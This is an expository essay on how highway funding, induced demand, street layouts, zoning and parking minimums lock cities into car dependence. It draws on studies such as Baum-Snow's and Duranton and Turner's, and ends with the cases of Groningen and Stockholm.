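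Dedicated funding can keep a policy going before anyone has built anything. With the fund in place, highways no longer had to compete each year with schools or defence for general tax revenue. More driving brought in more fuel tax, which paid for more roads. The highway users who had agreed to higher taxes could treat any other use of the money as a broken promise. Representative Hale Boggs, who sponsored the tax half of the bill, told the House that highway users had complained for years of paying large sums that the government spent elsewhere. The fund resembles the bargains Oliver Williamson described, which are deliberately made hard to change.

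This was never legally lock-in because, as Byrd pointed out, no Congress can commit a later one to a particular use of taxes. In practice, though, money with a dedicated source tends to continue unless somebody stops it, without the renewals that other funding needs.

In 2026, for example, Congress passed a stopgap because the 2021 transport law was about to expire. The stopgap continued trust fund programs at their existing levels until 11 December but did not renew about $38.6 billion a year in extra transport money, according to Fischler's *Senate stopgap won't renew $38B in state transportation funds*. APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026), a bulletin from the transit industry's association, says that this cut federal funding for transit by 20% and for passenger rail by 81%. Transit lost a smaller share because it now receives part of the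 trust fund. The expiring money also included $5.5 billion a year for bridge repairs, so a program's funding source mattered more than whether it served roads or rail.

A House committee had meanwhile approved a five-year, $580 billion bill that would draw on general taxes as well as the trust fund, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026). *Monday's Headlines Are High on Highways* (Aued, 2026) cites an Urban Institute estimate that the bill would raise the highway share of funding from 63% to 70% and cut transit funding by 23% after inflation. Less than two weeks before the December deadline, Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* reported that the full House had never voted on the bill and that Congress would probably pass another extension.

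### How roads and suburbs reinforce each other

If people are willing to spend half an hour travelling to work, they can live up to 10 miles from a downtown office at 20 miles an hour, and up to 20 miles away at 40 miles an hour. If fast roads ran in every direction, doubling the distance would put four times as much land within reach. With more land available to the same number of buyers, land prices fall, and families can afford bigger houses and gardens.

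Employers also moved to the suburbs. By Baum-Snow's figures, central cities had 20 million of the 40 million jobs in metropolitan areas in 1950, but only 27 million of 87 million in 1990. Some firms followed their workers. Manufacturers that could send goods by truck no longer needed to be near a port or a downtown rail terminal.

Transit works badly in places like this because a bus needs many passengers who live near its stops and are going the same way. On a route with 600 households within walking distance, passengers might fill a bus every ten minutes. In a new suburb with larger plots, only 200 households may live that close. If they ride as often, they will fill a bus only every half hour. A passenger who arrives at random then waits 15 minutes on average instead of five, which can start the same cycle of lost passengers and service cuts that hurt the streetcars.

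A household with poor transit has a strong reason to buy a car, and to buy a second car if two adults work in different suburbs. Once most voters drive, a politician who promises a wider road offers something to nearly all of them. The wider road then opens up land farther out.

A city can come to require a car for ordinary life without anyone in this loop wanting that outcome. A family chooses a house, an employer chooses a site, and a bus company cuts a route that loses money. The loop is a form of path dependence, but it could be weak or strong. If a new highway led only a few people to relocate, or if most of its capacity went unused, the loop would soon die out.

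### How far highways moved people out of cities

Counting highways and suburban residents can't show which caused which. A state might build a highway because people have already moved to the suburbs and are demanding one. It might also build one to rescue a declining downtown, and the highway would then appear to have caused a decline that began before it was built.

Baum-Snow dealt with this problem by using the map of interstate highways that the federal government approved in 1947. The plan's official purpose was to connect distant cities and serve national defence, so some cities got more routes than others of similar size because they lay between other important places. If those cities later lost more people from their centres, the highways are a likely cause, since the planners had not chosen the routes to suit local commuters.

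He studied 139 metropolitan areas between 1950 and 1990 and counted "rays", highways running from the central business district to the suburbs. A highway that passes right through a city counts as two. On average, each additional ray in the plan led to only about half a ray on the ground (0.51), because states moved some routes away from downtown and built others that were not in the plan. In one of his main estimates, an extra planned ray went with a central population about 6% lower, other things being equal. If half a ray goes with a loss of 6%, a whole ray goes with a loss of about 12%:

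0.063 / 0.51 ≈ 0.12

Economists call this method *instrumental variables*, and the plan is the instrument. The method uses only the differences in highway building that the plan predicts and leaves out those that arose from later local demand.

Baum-Snow thinks 12% is somewhat too high, because cities with more planned rays also got more highways in their suburbs, which had effects of their own. After adjusting for this and separately following cities from one census to the next, he settled on about 9% for each ray, or about 18% for a highway through the city. The effect took time to develop, and was about half as large when he measured it only up to 1970.

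The method fails if the planners gave more routes to cities that were going to spread out anyway. There is some reason to worry that they did. Weingroff notes that Thomas MacDonald and Herbert Fairbank, the officials behind the plan, expected urban freeways to strongly influence the shape of cities and wanted to place them accordingly. But planners could consider a city's shape when placing routes within it and still allocate routes among cities for national reasons.

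Two checks support Baum-Snow's use of the 1947 plan. Metropolitan areas that grew quickly in the 1940s later built more highways, but the plan had not given them more. He also tested whether the planned routes predicted population changes between 1910 and 1950, before almost any of the highways existed, and the estimated effect was practically zero. This second check is imperfect because he lacked good data on how city boundaries had changed, but the result makes it much less likely that the planned routes merely followed an existing trend.

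He calculates that without the interstate system, the population of the central cities would have grown by 8% instead of falling by 17%. Their metropolitan areas grew by 72%, so the cities would still have fallen far behind. Highways account for about a third of the gap, which is a large effect for a single policy, but most of the relative decline had other causes.

### How driving responds to new lanes

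Adding road capacity also leads people to drive more, an effect called *induced demand*. A woman might skip a cheaper supermarket across town when the trip takes 30 minutes, but start going once the city widens the road and the trip takes 20. Other people do the same, a delivery firm adds a route, and a family buys a house further out. The added traffic slows the trip again until nobody else finds it worth making.

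Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, measured how new roads affect traffic in 228 American metropolitan areas, using data from 1983, 1993 and 2003. Like Baum-Snow, they had to account for the fact that governments may build roads where they expect traffic. They compared areas with one another, followed changes within each area, and then used three old maps as instruments: the 1947 highway plan, the railways of 1898, and the routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850.

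Old routes are useful because they influenced where highways were built but could not have been a response to traffic in 1993. Explorers and railway builders looked for easy ways through the landscape, and highway engineers often followed their routes. Big cities tend to have more old routes and more traffic, so Duranton and Turner also had to adjust for population and geography.

A 10% increase in interstate lanes increased driving on interstates by 8.6% in the comparison between areas, 10.0% in the analysis of changes over time, and 10.3% with the three instruments together. The last figure is the paper's preferred estimate, with a margin of error of roughly two percentage points. Using the exploration routes as the only instrument gave a lower figure, 7.5%. Still, methods with different weaknesses all point to a large response. If driving rises in proportion to lanes, each lane ends up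 about as busy as before, so drivers have just as much reason to demand more lanes.

Duranton and Turner also estimated where the extra traffic came from:

| Source of the extra interstate driving | Share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Trucks and other commercial traffic | 19–29% |
| Existing households driving more | 9–39% |
| People moving to the area | 5–21% |
| Drivers switching from other roads | 0–10% |

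Together, the four sources explain only a third of the increase at the lower ends of their ranges, and nearly all of it only if every one is at its upper end. The small figure for drivers switching from other roads matters because a new highway that mainly took traffic off neighbouring streets would add much less driving overall.

A new road can still be useful when it fills with traffic. The woman in the example prefers the supermarket across town, and the delivery firm has new customers. A city that widens a road to relieve congestion will probably be disappointed, but the extra trips may still justify the expense. Drivers also delay one another without paying for it, so some of those trips leave people worse off overall. Duranton and Turner conclude that charging drivers for using busy roads is the main remaining option for reducing congestion.

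They found no evidence that adding buses reduced driving either. When a commuter switches to the bus, somebody else uses the space left on the road. This suggests that a city can't undo the loop just by running more buses, though better transit can still be very useful to its passengers. Duranton and Turner could say little about trains, because too few American cities had them.

Their data also cast doubt on the last step of the loop, in which traffic leads to more roads. After adjusting for other differences, they found that governments allocated interstate lanes with little regard to an area's traffic. Between 1983 and 2003, the average area's interstate lanes grew by only 12% while driving on them roughly doubled, and lanes per resident fell. New lanes can therefore explain only a small part of the growth in traffic in those years. By then the country had built most of the planned system,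 and the loop seems to have been much weaker than in the 1950s and 1960s.

Newer claims about induced demand often rely on a single road. In 2026 Aued listed a report that widening Houston's Katy Freeway to 26 lanes had only made traffic worse, and called this proof of induced demand. The report fits the theory, but traffic might have increased even without the widening. Duranton and Turner compared whole metropolitan areas partly because studies of individual roads show so little about traffic in the rest of a city.

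### The car-dependent system

In *The political economy of car dependence*, Mattioli, Roberts and colleagues define a car-dependent transport system as one in which people need high levels of car use to meet basic needs and cars have largely displaced lower-carbon alternatives. They argue that five elements sustain such a system: the car industry, the provision of roads and other car infrastructure, the political and economic interests behind urban sprawl, the provision of public transport, and the culture of owning and using cars.

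Since the 1920s, when manufacturers adopted all-steel bodies, car factories have needed expensive equipment that pays off only at high volumes. A few very large companies came to dominate the industry, and they can't easily shrink when sales fall. Households postpone buying cars in a recession, so whole regions may suddenly face unemployment. Governments respond with loans or incentives to buy cars, as they did after the 2008 financial crisis. Officials who depend on the industry for jobs and tax revenue may protect it even without lobbying, and decisions that favour cars can then look technical rather than political.

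Mattioli and colleagues argue that the links between the elements make the system particularly hard to change. This is plausible and would explain why a city that improves only its buses gets disappointing results. But they reviewed existing research and chose examples from many countries and periods to illustrate the system, so they can't say how much each element contributes. A powerful car industry doesn't by itself produce American levels of car dependence, since Germany and Japan have huge car industries and much better public transport than most of the United States.

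### Whether cities would have spread anyway

In a critique of Baum-Snow's study, Cox, Gordon and Redfearn (2008) describe suburbanization as a long trend that reflects consumer preferences, rising wealth, and improvements in transport and communications (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *How much did highways really matter for suburbanization?*, 2009). The trend began in the late nineteenth century, when streetcars allowed people to live further from work. As families grow richer, many want more space, and land is cheaper at the edge of a city.

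This explanation is compatible with Baum-Snow's results, since it includes better transport among the causes and he attributes only about a third of the cities' relative decline to highways. Wealth and highways also reinforce each other, because a richer family can afford a car and a highway makes the car more useful. Baum-Snow mentions research on other causes, including crime, white families' reactions to racial change, and the desegregation of city schools. His figures suggest that escaping city government was not the only motive. Many cities annexed land as they grew, and the combined population within their official boundaries rose by 14%, so many people who moved outwards still lived in the same city.

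Comparing the United States with other rich countries partly separates the effects of highways from those of wealth. Western Europe and Japan also became wealthy after World War II, and their cities spread out too, so the American highway program can't have been necessary for suburbs to grow. But people there drive considerably less than Americans do, so wealth alone doesn't determine how much a country relies on cars.

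International comparisons can't isolate the effect of highways, because the other countries also built motorways and differ from the United States in fuel taxes, transit, available land and building rules. Repeating Baum-Snow's method within each country would be more informative, because it compares cities that got different numbers of motorways for reasons unrelated to their own growth.

Wealth and preferences also explain why people moved to suburbs better than they explain why people came to need a car there. Residents of the early streetcar suburbs had more space than people downtown and could still walk to a stop and take the streetcar to work.

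## Street layouts, zoning and parking rules

In many suburbs built for cars, a house may be 200 yards from a bus stop in a straight line but half a mile away by road, because its street is a cul-de-sac. Better buses or new laws would not by themselves shorten that walk.

### Why streets outlast buildings

A street is also the boundary of every property along it. To move it, a city has to take land from the owners on one side and find a use for the strip left over on the other. Someone who owned a whole district could redraw its streets without anyone else's agreement, but when hundreds of people own the land, each has to agree or be forced to sell, and anyone who holds out may get a better price.

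Cities also bury water pipes, sewers, gas mains and cables under the street, where workers can dig without entering private land. Builders can connect a new building to the existing pipes. If the city moved the street, it would have to lay new ones or leave the old ones under private land.

These obstacles remain even when the buildings are gone. The Great Fire of 1666 destroyed about 13,000 houses in London, and within days Christopher Wren proposed a new city of broad, straight avenues. But owners wanted to rebuild on their own plots, and the city had neither the money to buy them out nor a complete record of who owned what. It widened some streets, added a few and otherwise kept the old layout. London had far less infrastructure underground than a modern city, so divided ownership alone seems to have been enough to prevent a new layout.

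The architect Daniel Burnham proposed new boulevards for San Francisco in 1905, and the earthquake and fire of 1906 cleared much of the land they would have needed. Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball (2015), in *A century of sprawl in the United States*, give San Francisco as one example of a city rebuilt on an almost identical street network.

Vialard (2023), in *Intelligibility of Post-War Reconstruction in French Bombed Cities*, reports that some bombed French cities adopted a new layout after the Second World War, while others recreated the old streets but made them wider or straighter. French law allowed the authorities to pool the plots in a ruined district and give each owner a new one. A destroyed city's layout therefore seems to be locked in largely because it is hard to get all the owners to move together, just as it was hard to get all the railways in the American South to change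 gauge together.

Joining two dead-end streets is a smaller job, but still a hard one. If two cul-de-sacs stop 60 yards apart with houses between them, somebody has to buy and demolish at least one house to connect them. The neighbours, who chose their homes partly for the quiet, would get the through traffic. Several hundred households would save a few minutes on some trips, but they may not know that anyone is considering the road. A footpath needs only a narrow strip between two gardens and brings no cars. McGill University's *Connected streets promote urban resilience* mentions such paths in many Danish cities and in Davis and Irvine, California.

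### How American streets became disconnected

A simple measure of street connectivity is the average number of streets that meet at each junction, counting a dead end as a junction with one street. Network theorists call this the *mean nodal degree*. In a grid it is close to four. A road with five cul-de-sacs branching off it has five junctions where three streets meet and five dead ends, so the average is (5 × 3 + 5 × 1) / 10 = 2. Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball used this average together with the share of dead ends and the share of junctions where at least four streets meet.

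The study used tax records to date streets because reconstructing a century of change from old maps would have been slow. The records give the year each building was built, which suggests when the street beside it was laid. They cover about 23 million plots in 226 counties, which contain about a third of the country's urban population. The method dates only streets that exist today, so it can't show how many others have disappeared.

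New streets became less connected from the mid-1920s, before the postwar era of mass car ownership, and the trend sped up after 1950. Cars already influenced some street design in the 1920s. Radburn, New Jersey, a much-copied development designed in 1928, used cul-de-sacs to keep through traffic away from houses, at a time when drivers were killing thousands of children a year. The Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages and so influenced what developers built, recommended cul-de-sacs in 1936.

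The average for new junctions fell to about 2.60 in 1994, then rose to about 2.83 by 2012, roughly its level in the 1960s. *Off the Grid... and Back Again?* (2020), which used different data and a wider set of measures, also found a decline from 1940 to the 1990s and a partial recovery since. The street network as a whole kept getting less connected until about 2012, because new streets were better connected than those of 1994 but still less connected than the existing average, which included the old gridded city centres.

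What caused the turn is unclear. Fuel prices are an unlikely explanation, since gasoline prices rose after 2000 and an earlier spike around 1980 had no such effect. Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball suggest that the turn was influenced by New Urbanism, a movement of architects and planners who favour walkable neighbourhoods. The movement's main organization was founded only in 1993, so it can hardly have changed the streets of 1994 by itself, but New Urbanist ideas had been spreading for some years.

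Local rules that promote connected streets may have helped. The two counties with the largest improvement contain Austin and Charlotte, which both have such policies. Yet the wider metropolitan areas around Austin, Charlotte and Portland ranked in the middle or near the bottom, even though all three cities have had these policies for a long time. A city's rules don't bind the suburbs outside its borders, which is one reason Virginia adopted statewide standards in 2009.

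### Whether disconnected places stay disconnected

Metropolitan areas with poorly connected streets in 1991 also tended to build the least connected new streets between 1999 and 2013. Atlanta was among the least connected. At the county level, development from more than 50 years earlier strongly predicted what developers built recently.

Path dependence probably explains part of this pattern. A developer makes more money from car-oriented houses where everything nearby is already built for cars, and a walkable neighbourhood has less appeal when there is nothing nearby to walk to. But steep hills, or voters who like driving, could produce the same pattern in 1950 and 2010 even if the old streets had no influence on the new ones. Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball acknowledge this, and their correlations can't separate the two explanations.

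The turn of the 1990s also shows that earlier street layouts did not fully determine later ones. New streets became more connected in both city centres and distant suburbs, so nearly all places improved while keeping their relative positions. Existing streets are locked in, but the design of the next subdivision is at most path dependent, and a change in fashion or regulation can alter it within a few years.

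Outside the United States, the average number of streets at a junction can be a misleading measure of how well streets connect. Most junctions in Tokyo have only three, yet people can walk almost anywhere directly. For their worldwide studies, Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball therefore combined 13 measures into a single index. It includes how much further people must travel by road than in a straight line, and how many streets are the only link between two parts of the network, like the entrance to a gated community. They used maps from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers edit, and satellite images to estimate when each area was built up.

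According to SSTI's *The shifting geography of sprawl* (2020), Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball's 2020 results showed streets becoming steadily less connected from 1975 until about 1999, after which connectivity levelled out. Their *A high-resolution global time series of street-network sprawl* (2025), which uses newer data up to 2019, found a steeper decline in most regions and no general plateau. Recent development in Southeast Asia is especially disconnected, while Argentina and Japan have well-connected streets with very different layouts. UC Santa Cruz's *Global study of street networks reveals growing urban sprawl* (2020) reports that gated communities are becoming more common in many parts of the world.

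The timing makes this trend more serious. Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball think street building will probably peak in the 2020s, along with the growth of the world's urban population, so cities are now making an unusually large number of near-permanent choices.

People who live on disconnected streets own more cars. Urbanism Next's *More Connected Urban Roads Decreases US GHG Emissions* reports an estimate that 10% better connectivity is associated with about 1.5% fewer vehicles. The effect is modest, and some of it may reflect families who already wanted to drive choosing to live on a cul-de-sac, but it applies to every household that lives there for as long as the street layout lasts.

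### Los Angeles after the streetcar

A neighbourhood's density can outlast the reason for it, even though buildings are easier to replace than streets. Los Angeles had one of the world's largest streetcar networks, but stopped expanding it in the early 1920s and removed the last rails in 1963. Brooks and Lutz (2019), in *Vestiges of Transit*, found that the streetcars' influence on density had not faded in the decades since.

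*Long Dead Streetcars Still Shape L.A. Neighborhoods*, the researchers' own account in Zócalo Public Square, reports that places in Los Angeles County within half a kilometre of a former streetcar route were more than twice as dense as places two kilometres away. The researchers calculated the distance from each of the county's 2.3 million properties to the nearest former route, assigned each property its neighbourhood's population density, and averaged the results in groups of 400. In 1940, density close to the routes was about 3,000 people per square kilometre higher than it was 2.7 kilometres away, and the gap was the same in 2010.

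The relative gap in population density shrank. Density near the routes rose from a little over 3,000 people per square kilometre to just under 6,000, so density in the distant areas must have risen from very low to nearly 3,000. Still, the newcomers did not even out the density, although most of them arrived by car and had no use for a streetcar stop.

Streetcar companies may have chosen good locations, but when Brooks and Lutz adjusted for features such as the distance to major roads and modern transit, these explained only about a third of the pattern. Brooks and Denoeux (2021) note in *What if you build it and they don't come?* that the relationship is just as strong among buildings constructed after 1963, so old buildings can't be the whole explanation either.

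Zoning and clustering remain as possible explanations for the higher density near the old streetcar routes. Zoning rules are local limits on what owners may build on their land and how they may use it. When Los Angeles adopted its first general zoning code in 1922, officials had little reason to outlaw existing buildings, so they allowed more construction near the streetcars. Land near the old routes is still about 40% more likely to have non-residential zoning, and where housing is allowed, the rules permit 25% more homes. Once Brooks and Lutz accounted for zoning, properties near the routes were no denser than others.

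About 30% of properties have changed zoning category since 1922, and most of those changes reduced what owners could build. But the changes were no more common near the old streetcar routes than elsewhere, so the relative zoning pattern survived. Much of the housing from the streetcar era would be illegal to build now (UCLA Lewis Center, 2019).

Clustering works through the market. A café opens where people already live close together, and then makes the next apartment building there more attractive. Brooks and Denoeux think clustering contributes, but say the Los Angeles research never managed to measure it satisfactorily. They doubt it is the only cause, because the benefits of being close to other firms and people have changed so much since the 1890s.

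The effect of zoning on its own is also uncertain. Officials may permit apartments near the old routes because landowners and residents there want them, in which case the rules reflect demand more than they constrain it. Brooks and Lutz could not separate the effect of zoning from that of demand, and the two probably reinforce each other. The case for path dependence is strong either way, since a transport system that no longer exists still predicts where people live. The evidence that this pattern is inefficient is weaker, because dense neighbourhoods are useful to later bus and rail lines, and when Los Angeles returned to rail, the new lines largely followed the old routes.

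Brooks and Denoeux use the same idea to compare two rapid bus systems. Within seven years of opening, Bogotá's system carried more than one in four residents, while Jakarta's carried fewer than one in twenty. Bogotá had grown up around five streetcar lines and a grid, whereas Jakarta had a single line and no grid. But Jakarta also let other vehicles clog its bus lanes, and its buses were uncomfortable, so a comparison of these two cities can't show how much their history mattered.

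### How parking rules limit what fits on a lot

In the United States, local zoning codes usually include parking minimums, which require a certain number of spaces for each home, shop or office. Columbus, Ohio, introduced one for apartment buildings in 1923, and most American cities followed after the Second World War.

Their effect depends on how much land a parked car needs. A space itself takes about 160 square feet, but drivers also need an aisle to reach it, so a surface parking lot uses about 330 square feet per car. Suppose a developer has 12,000 square feet of usable land and may build three storeys. Each apartment, with its share of the hallways and stairs, has 1,000 square feet of floor space and so covers 333 square feet of ground. If the city requires *r* spaces per home, the number of homes that fit is

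12,000 / (333 + 330*r*)

| Spaces required per home | Ground needed per home (sq ft) | Homes that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 333 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 498 | 24 |
| 1 | 663 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 828 | 14 |
| 2 | 993 | 12 |

A requirement of one parking space per home halves the number of apartments, and parking then takes up as much land as the building. Allowing taller buildings doesn't help much. A fourth storey would add 12 homes if no parking were required, but only two if each home needed a space, because the extra parking would take up land that the building now occupies.

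The developer could save land by putting the cars in a garage, but a garage often costs tens of thousands of dollars per space. Even without a rule, the developer might provide parking, since many tenants will pay for it. The table shows only what a parking minimum forbids, so it takes experience to learn what developers would build without one.

### Shoup's critique and the fear of spillover

Donald Shoup, who taught urban planning at UCLA, did much to turn opinion against parking minimums. In *The High Cost of Free Parking* (2005), he argued that planners had no sound basis for the number of spaces they required. They copied other cities or relied on a handbook from the Institute of Transportation Engineers, whose surveys mostly counted cars at the busiest time of day at suburban sites with free parking. The handbook gave an average of 9.95 spaces per 1,000 square feet for fast-food restaurants,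 but floor area and the number of parked cars were almost unrelated across the 18 restaurants surveyed.

Shoup also described a feedback loop. Minimums produce so much parking that its price falls to zero. Free parking encourages people to drive, so the next survey finds more parked cars, which seems to justify the minimums. Everybody, including people without a car, pays for the spaces through rents and shop prices. C. J. Gabbe and Gregory Pierce estimated in 2017 that a garage space adds about 17% to the rent of an American apartment.

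Parking minimums are usually defended as a way to protect neighbours. If a new building has 36 apartments and no parking, its residents may park on nearby streets, where earlier residents then can't find a space. The developer saves money but inconveniences other people. Critics of path dependence would recognize this as a real problem that a free market doesn't solve on its own.

Shoup replied that spillover happens because cities give away space at the curb. He proposed that cities charge whatever price leaves one or two spaces empty on each block, spend the money on that neighbourhood, and abolish parking minimums. In principle this is a better solution, since it charges the people who use the street instead of everyone who rents an apartment. But it is politically harder, because residents who have parked free for years tend to regard the space outside their house as theirs.

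The spillover argument also assumes that people will own the same number of cars wherever they live. Adam Millard-Ball and three colleagues tested this assumption in San Francisco, where lotteries decide who gets affordable apartments. The winners had little choice of building, so those in buildings with plenty of parking should have been much like those in buildings without it. Households that happened to get parking were considerably more likely to own a car and drove more often, but were no more likely to have a job. This is better evidence than most comparisons of neighbourhoods, because households ended up in their buildings largely by chance. The result may not hold in a suburb with poor transit, where more people would keep their cars and look for space on the street.

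### What happened after repeal

In 2004, London replaced its minimum parking requirements for housing with maximums. Zhan Guo and Shuai Ren compared developments from before and after the change and found that the supply of parking in new housing fell by about 40%. They attributed 98% of the fall to the end of the minimums and 2% to the new maximums, so developers had been building parking mainly because the rules required it.

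Seattle reduced or removed its parking requirements near frequent transit in 2012. Gabbe, Pierce and Gordon Clowers studied 868 residential developments from the following years and found that they had 40% less parking than the old rules would have required. The difference was about 18,000 spaces, which saved an estimated $537 million, or roughly $30,000 a space. The saving may be somewhat overstated, because some developers would probably have obtained exemptions under the old rules.

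Buffalo abolished its minimum parking requirements citywide in 2017. Daniel Hess and Jeffrey Rehler examined 36 large developments from the next two years and found that 47% had less parking than the old code required. Mixed-use projects provided 53% fewer spaces than the old minimum, while single-use projects as a group exceeded it, perhaps because their developers or lenders stuck to familiar practice.

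These studies show clearly that parking minimums had forced many developers to build more parking than they wanted. They provide less evidence on whether repeal leads to more homes or lower rents, which also depend on interest rates, land prices and the rest of the zoning code.

Reform has since spread from cities to states. In May 2025 Washington State barred its larger cities from requiring more than one parking space per house or half a space per apartment, and from requiring any for small homes. The cities have until 2027 or later to comply. Denver abolished its parking minimums in August 2025. Later that year Connecticut passed a law ending minimums for most residential developments of fewer than 16 homes, starting in July 2026. It is too early to measure the results, since a building often takes several years to plan and finish.

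### Rules and the buildings they leave behind

A council can repeal a parking minimum in one evening and restore it just as quickly. Portland, Oregon, had exempted apartments near frequent transit from parking minimums, but in 2013, after neighbours protested about new buildings without parking, it imposed minimums on buildings in those areas with more than 30 apartments. A decade later it abolished minimums throughout the city. Rules like these are inexpensive to change, but they persist because people defend them or because nobody has a strong enough reason to repeal them.

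Buildings change slowly after a city removes its parking minimums. If the city replaces 1% of its buildings each year, about 82% of the old ones will still be there after 20 years, with whatever parking their builders had to provide. Parking lots can change faster, because the owner of a half-empty lot can now build on land the old rule would have reserved for parking, without demolishing anything.

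Repealing parking requirements can also bring old buildings back into use. Many downtown Los Angeles office buildings predated the parking rules and had no room for the spaces that conversion to housing would have required. In 1999 the city let owners convert them without adding parking, and developers created nearly 7,000 homes there over the next decade. The ordinance relaxed other rules too, so the new homes can't all be attributed to the parking change.

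In Tysons, a business district outside Washington, the street layout changed more slowly than the zoning and transit. The district was built entirely around cars, and the region's rail system reached it in 2014. Fairfax County allowed much denser housing and encouraged developers to break up the large blocks. By 2021, according to Brooks and Denoeux, Tysons had about 12,000 homes and approval for another 30,000, but had made less progress in turning its wide roads and long blocks into streets where people could comfortably walk.

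## Cities that reduced their dependence on cars

Groningen in the Netherlands, Stockholm and New York had an easier start than Tysons because each had an old centre that many people could already reach without driving. Each cut car traffic there mainly by restricting drivers or charging them.

### The Dutch change of policy

Dutch cities had also been growing more dependent on cars. Cycling declined in the 1950s and 1960s, and around 1970 Utrecht drained part of the old moat around its centre to build a motorway. By the early 1970s, traffic was killing more than 3,000 people a year in the Netherlands, including more than 400 children in 1971. Parents and other campaigners blocked streets and formed a movement called Stop de Kindermoord ("stop the child murder"). After the oil embargo of October 1973, the government banned Sunday driving for about two months.

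American parents were just as angry in the 1920s, but they lost. The Dutch campaigners had an advantage because millions of people still cycled, so they were defending something familiar. The deaths, the protests and the oil crisis came so close together that it is hard to say how much each contributed.

*Intra-Party Democracy in Groningen Early in the 1970s* (Tsubohara, 2005) describes how young left-wing activists gained influence in the city's Labour party during the 1960s and entered the council in large numbers in 1970. In 1974 Labour won 18 of the 39 seats and governed with other left-wing parties. One of the activists, Max van den Berg, took charge of urban planning.

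His traffic plan used one-way streets to divide the inner city into four sectors. Drivers could enter each sector from the ring road, but to reach another sector they had to return to the ring road and drive around. Pedestrians and cyclists could still go straight across. The inner city covers only 0.3 square miles, according to *Groningen*, a summary in a transport research database. A square of that size is about 0.55 miles across, which takes 11 minutes to walk and three or four to cycle, so many short trips became slower by car than by any other means.

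Most of this required only signs, as in Los Angeles in 1925, but the city also turned a seven-lane road into a bus station. The public had very little say. When the city revealed the plan in July 1975, business owners protested so strongly that officials redrew it within 14 days and made the pedestrian area smaller. Officials held one information evening for businesses and one for residents in early September, and the council approved the plan on 17 September. Business organizations predicted catastrophe and kept pressing for changes after the plan took effect in September 1977. The city did not finish revising it until 1982.

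*Democracy in the Traffic Circulation Plan for the Central Area* (Tsubohara, 2018) reports that car traffic in the inner city fell by 47% and the number of pedestrians in the centre rose by 22%, though the database summary gives the fall in car traffic as 44%. Some of those cars will have moved to the ring road, so total driving fell by less. Shopkeepers now accept the plan, and no group is asking for its repeal.

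The Hague copied the idea in 2009, with three sectors. Its planners expected traffic on the surrounding ring to rise by about 16%, and by 32% on one stretch. More than 30 residents' and business organizations opposed the plan, as did most speakers at public hearings, but the council passed it with few changes. Tsubohara finds that the plan reduced pollution in the inner city without harming the economy there. He concludes that elected parties with a clear program can serve the public interest better than public participation does. Two successful plans are weak evidence for such a general claim, and councils in the 1960s used the same power to push motorways through cities.

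### How much depended on compact streets

Groningen's plan would have achieved much less in a place where the nearest shop was three miles away. But its centre was just as compact when it was filling up with cars, and many British towns with equally old and narrow streets have little cycling today. Groningen's surviving streets made the reversal possible, but the council still had to take space from drivers.

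Good cycling routes alone would probably not have been enough to reduce dependence on cars. *Drivers' Perspectives of Car Dependence* (Metz, 2023) compares Copenhagen and London, where people make 28% and 2.5% of trips by bicycle. The share of trips by car is almost the same, at 32% in Copenhagen and 35% in London. The main difference is that people who cycle in Copenhagen would take buses and trains in London. In a study of new cycle routes in eight British cities, only 5% of the cyclists said they would otherwise have gone by car.

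### Stockholm's trial and referendum

Before Stockholm charged for driving into the city, trips on its main roads often took about three times as long as on empty roads. The city also had good public transport, which carried 60 to 65% of motorized trips to and from the centre and about 80% at rush hour. Economists had recommended a congestion charge for decades without winning over voters or politicians.

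Stockholm's congestion charge came about through coalition bargaining. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, recounts that before the 2002 election the city's Social Democratic mayor promised there would be no tolls. Her party then needed the small Green party's support to form a national government, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of the charge in return. Opponents called for a referendum because they were sure they would win. The Social Democrats quietly welcomed it, since people could vote against the charge without voting against the party. Eliasson thinks it was crucial that the referendum took place after the trial.

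The trial ran from January to July 2006. Cameras and electronic tags recorded cars at 18 points around the inner city, and drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor, about €1 to €2, each time they passed one of these points in either direction on a weekday. The aim was to cut traffic by 10 to 15%, and traffic fell by about 22%. Time lost to congestion on the main roads in and out fell by a third in the morning peak and by half in the afternoon.

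Relatively few drivers had to make a big change. On any given day, about two-thirds of the drivers crossing the boundary did so three days a week or less. Someone who drove in three times a week could cut her driving into the centre by a third by taking the train once, without giving up her car. Eliasson cites a survey suggesting that nearly half of the trips that disappeared were commutes that switched to public transport. Most of the rest were shopping or leisure trips that people made elsewhere or less often, and business trips that firms combined or dropped. Very few drivers switched to the free bypass.

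When the trial ended and the charge was lifted, traffic quickly rose again but stayed 5 to 10% below its 2005 level. This suggests that between a quarter and a half of the reduction had become habit and the rest depended on the price, although roadworks and faulty equipment made the counts less reliable in that period.

When the charge returned in August 2007, traffic fell again. In 2013 it was still 22% below the 2005 level, even though the population had grown and inflation had made the charge cheaper in real terms. Induced demand did not fill the roads again, because drivers attracted by the extra space also had to pay to use it.

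### How Stockholm's voters changed their minds

Just before the trial, only 34% of people said they would probably or most likely vote for a permanent charge, Eliasson told TransportXtra. Another poll put support at 43%. In September 2006, 53% voted in favour, and support later rose to more than two-thirds. Newspaper coverage changed even more, with the share of negative articles falling from 39% to 22% and the share of positive ones rising from 3% to 42%.

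People often accept whatever arrangement they live with, but that can't fully explain Stockholm's vote, because the city had switched the charge off at the end of July. By September, drivers had experienced traffic with and without it. Voters in Edinburgh and Manchester had no such experience when they rejected proposed charges in 2005 and 2008, each by roughly three to one or more. But experience doesn't guarantee support. Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, introduced a charge in 2013, and 57% voted against it in an advisory referendum the following year. The city kept it anyway, because the revenue was helping to pay for a large construction program.

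Money also helped the charge gain lasting support among Stockholm's politicians. The conservative and liberal parties that had opposed it took power in 2006 and respected the referendum. The national and regional governments then agreed on a ten-year infrastructure package worth about €10 billion. They set aside the revenue from the charge, which was meant to reduce traffic, for a new motorway bypass. A later agreement raised the charge to help finance an extension of the metro.

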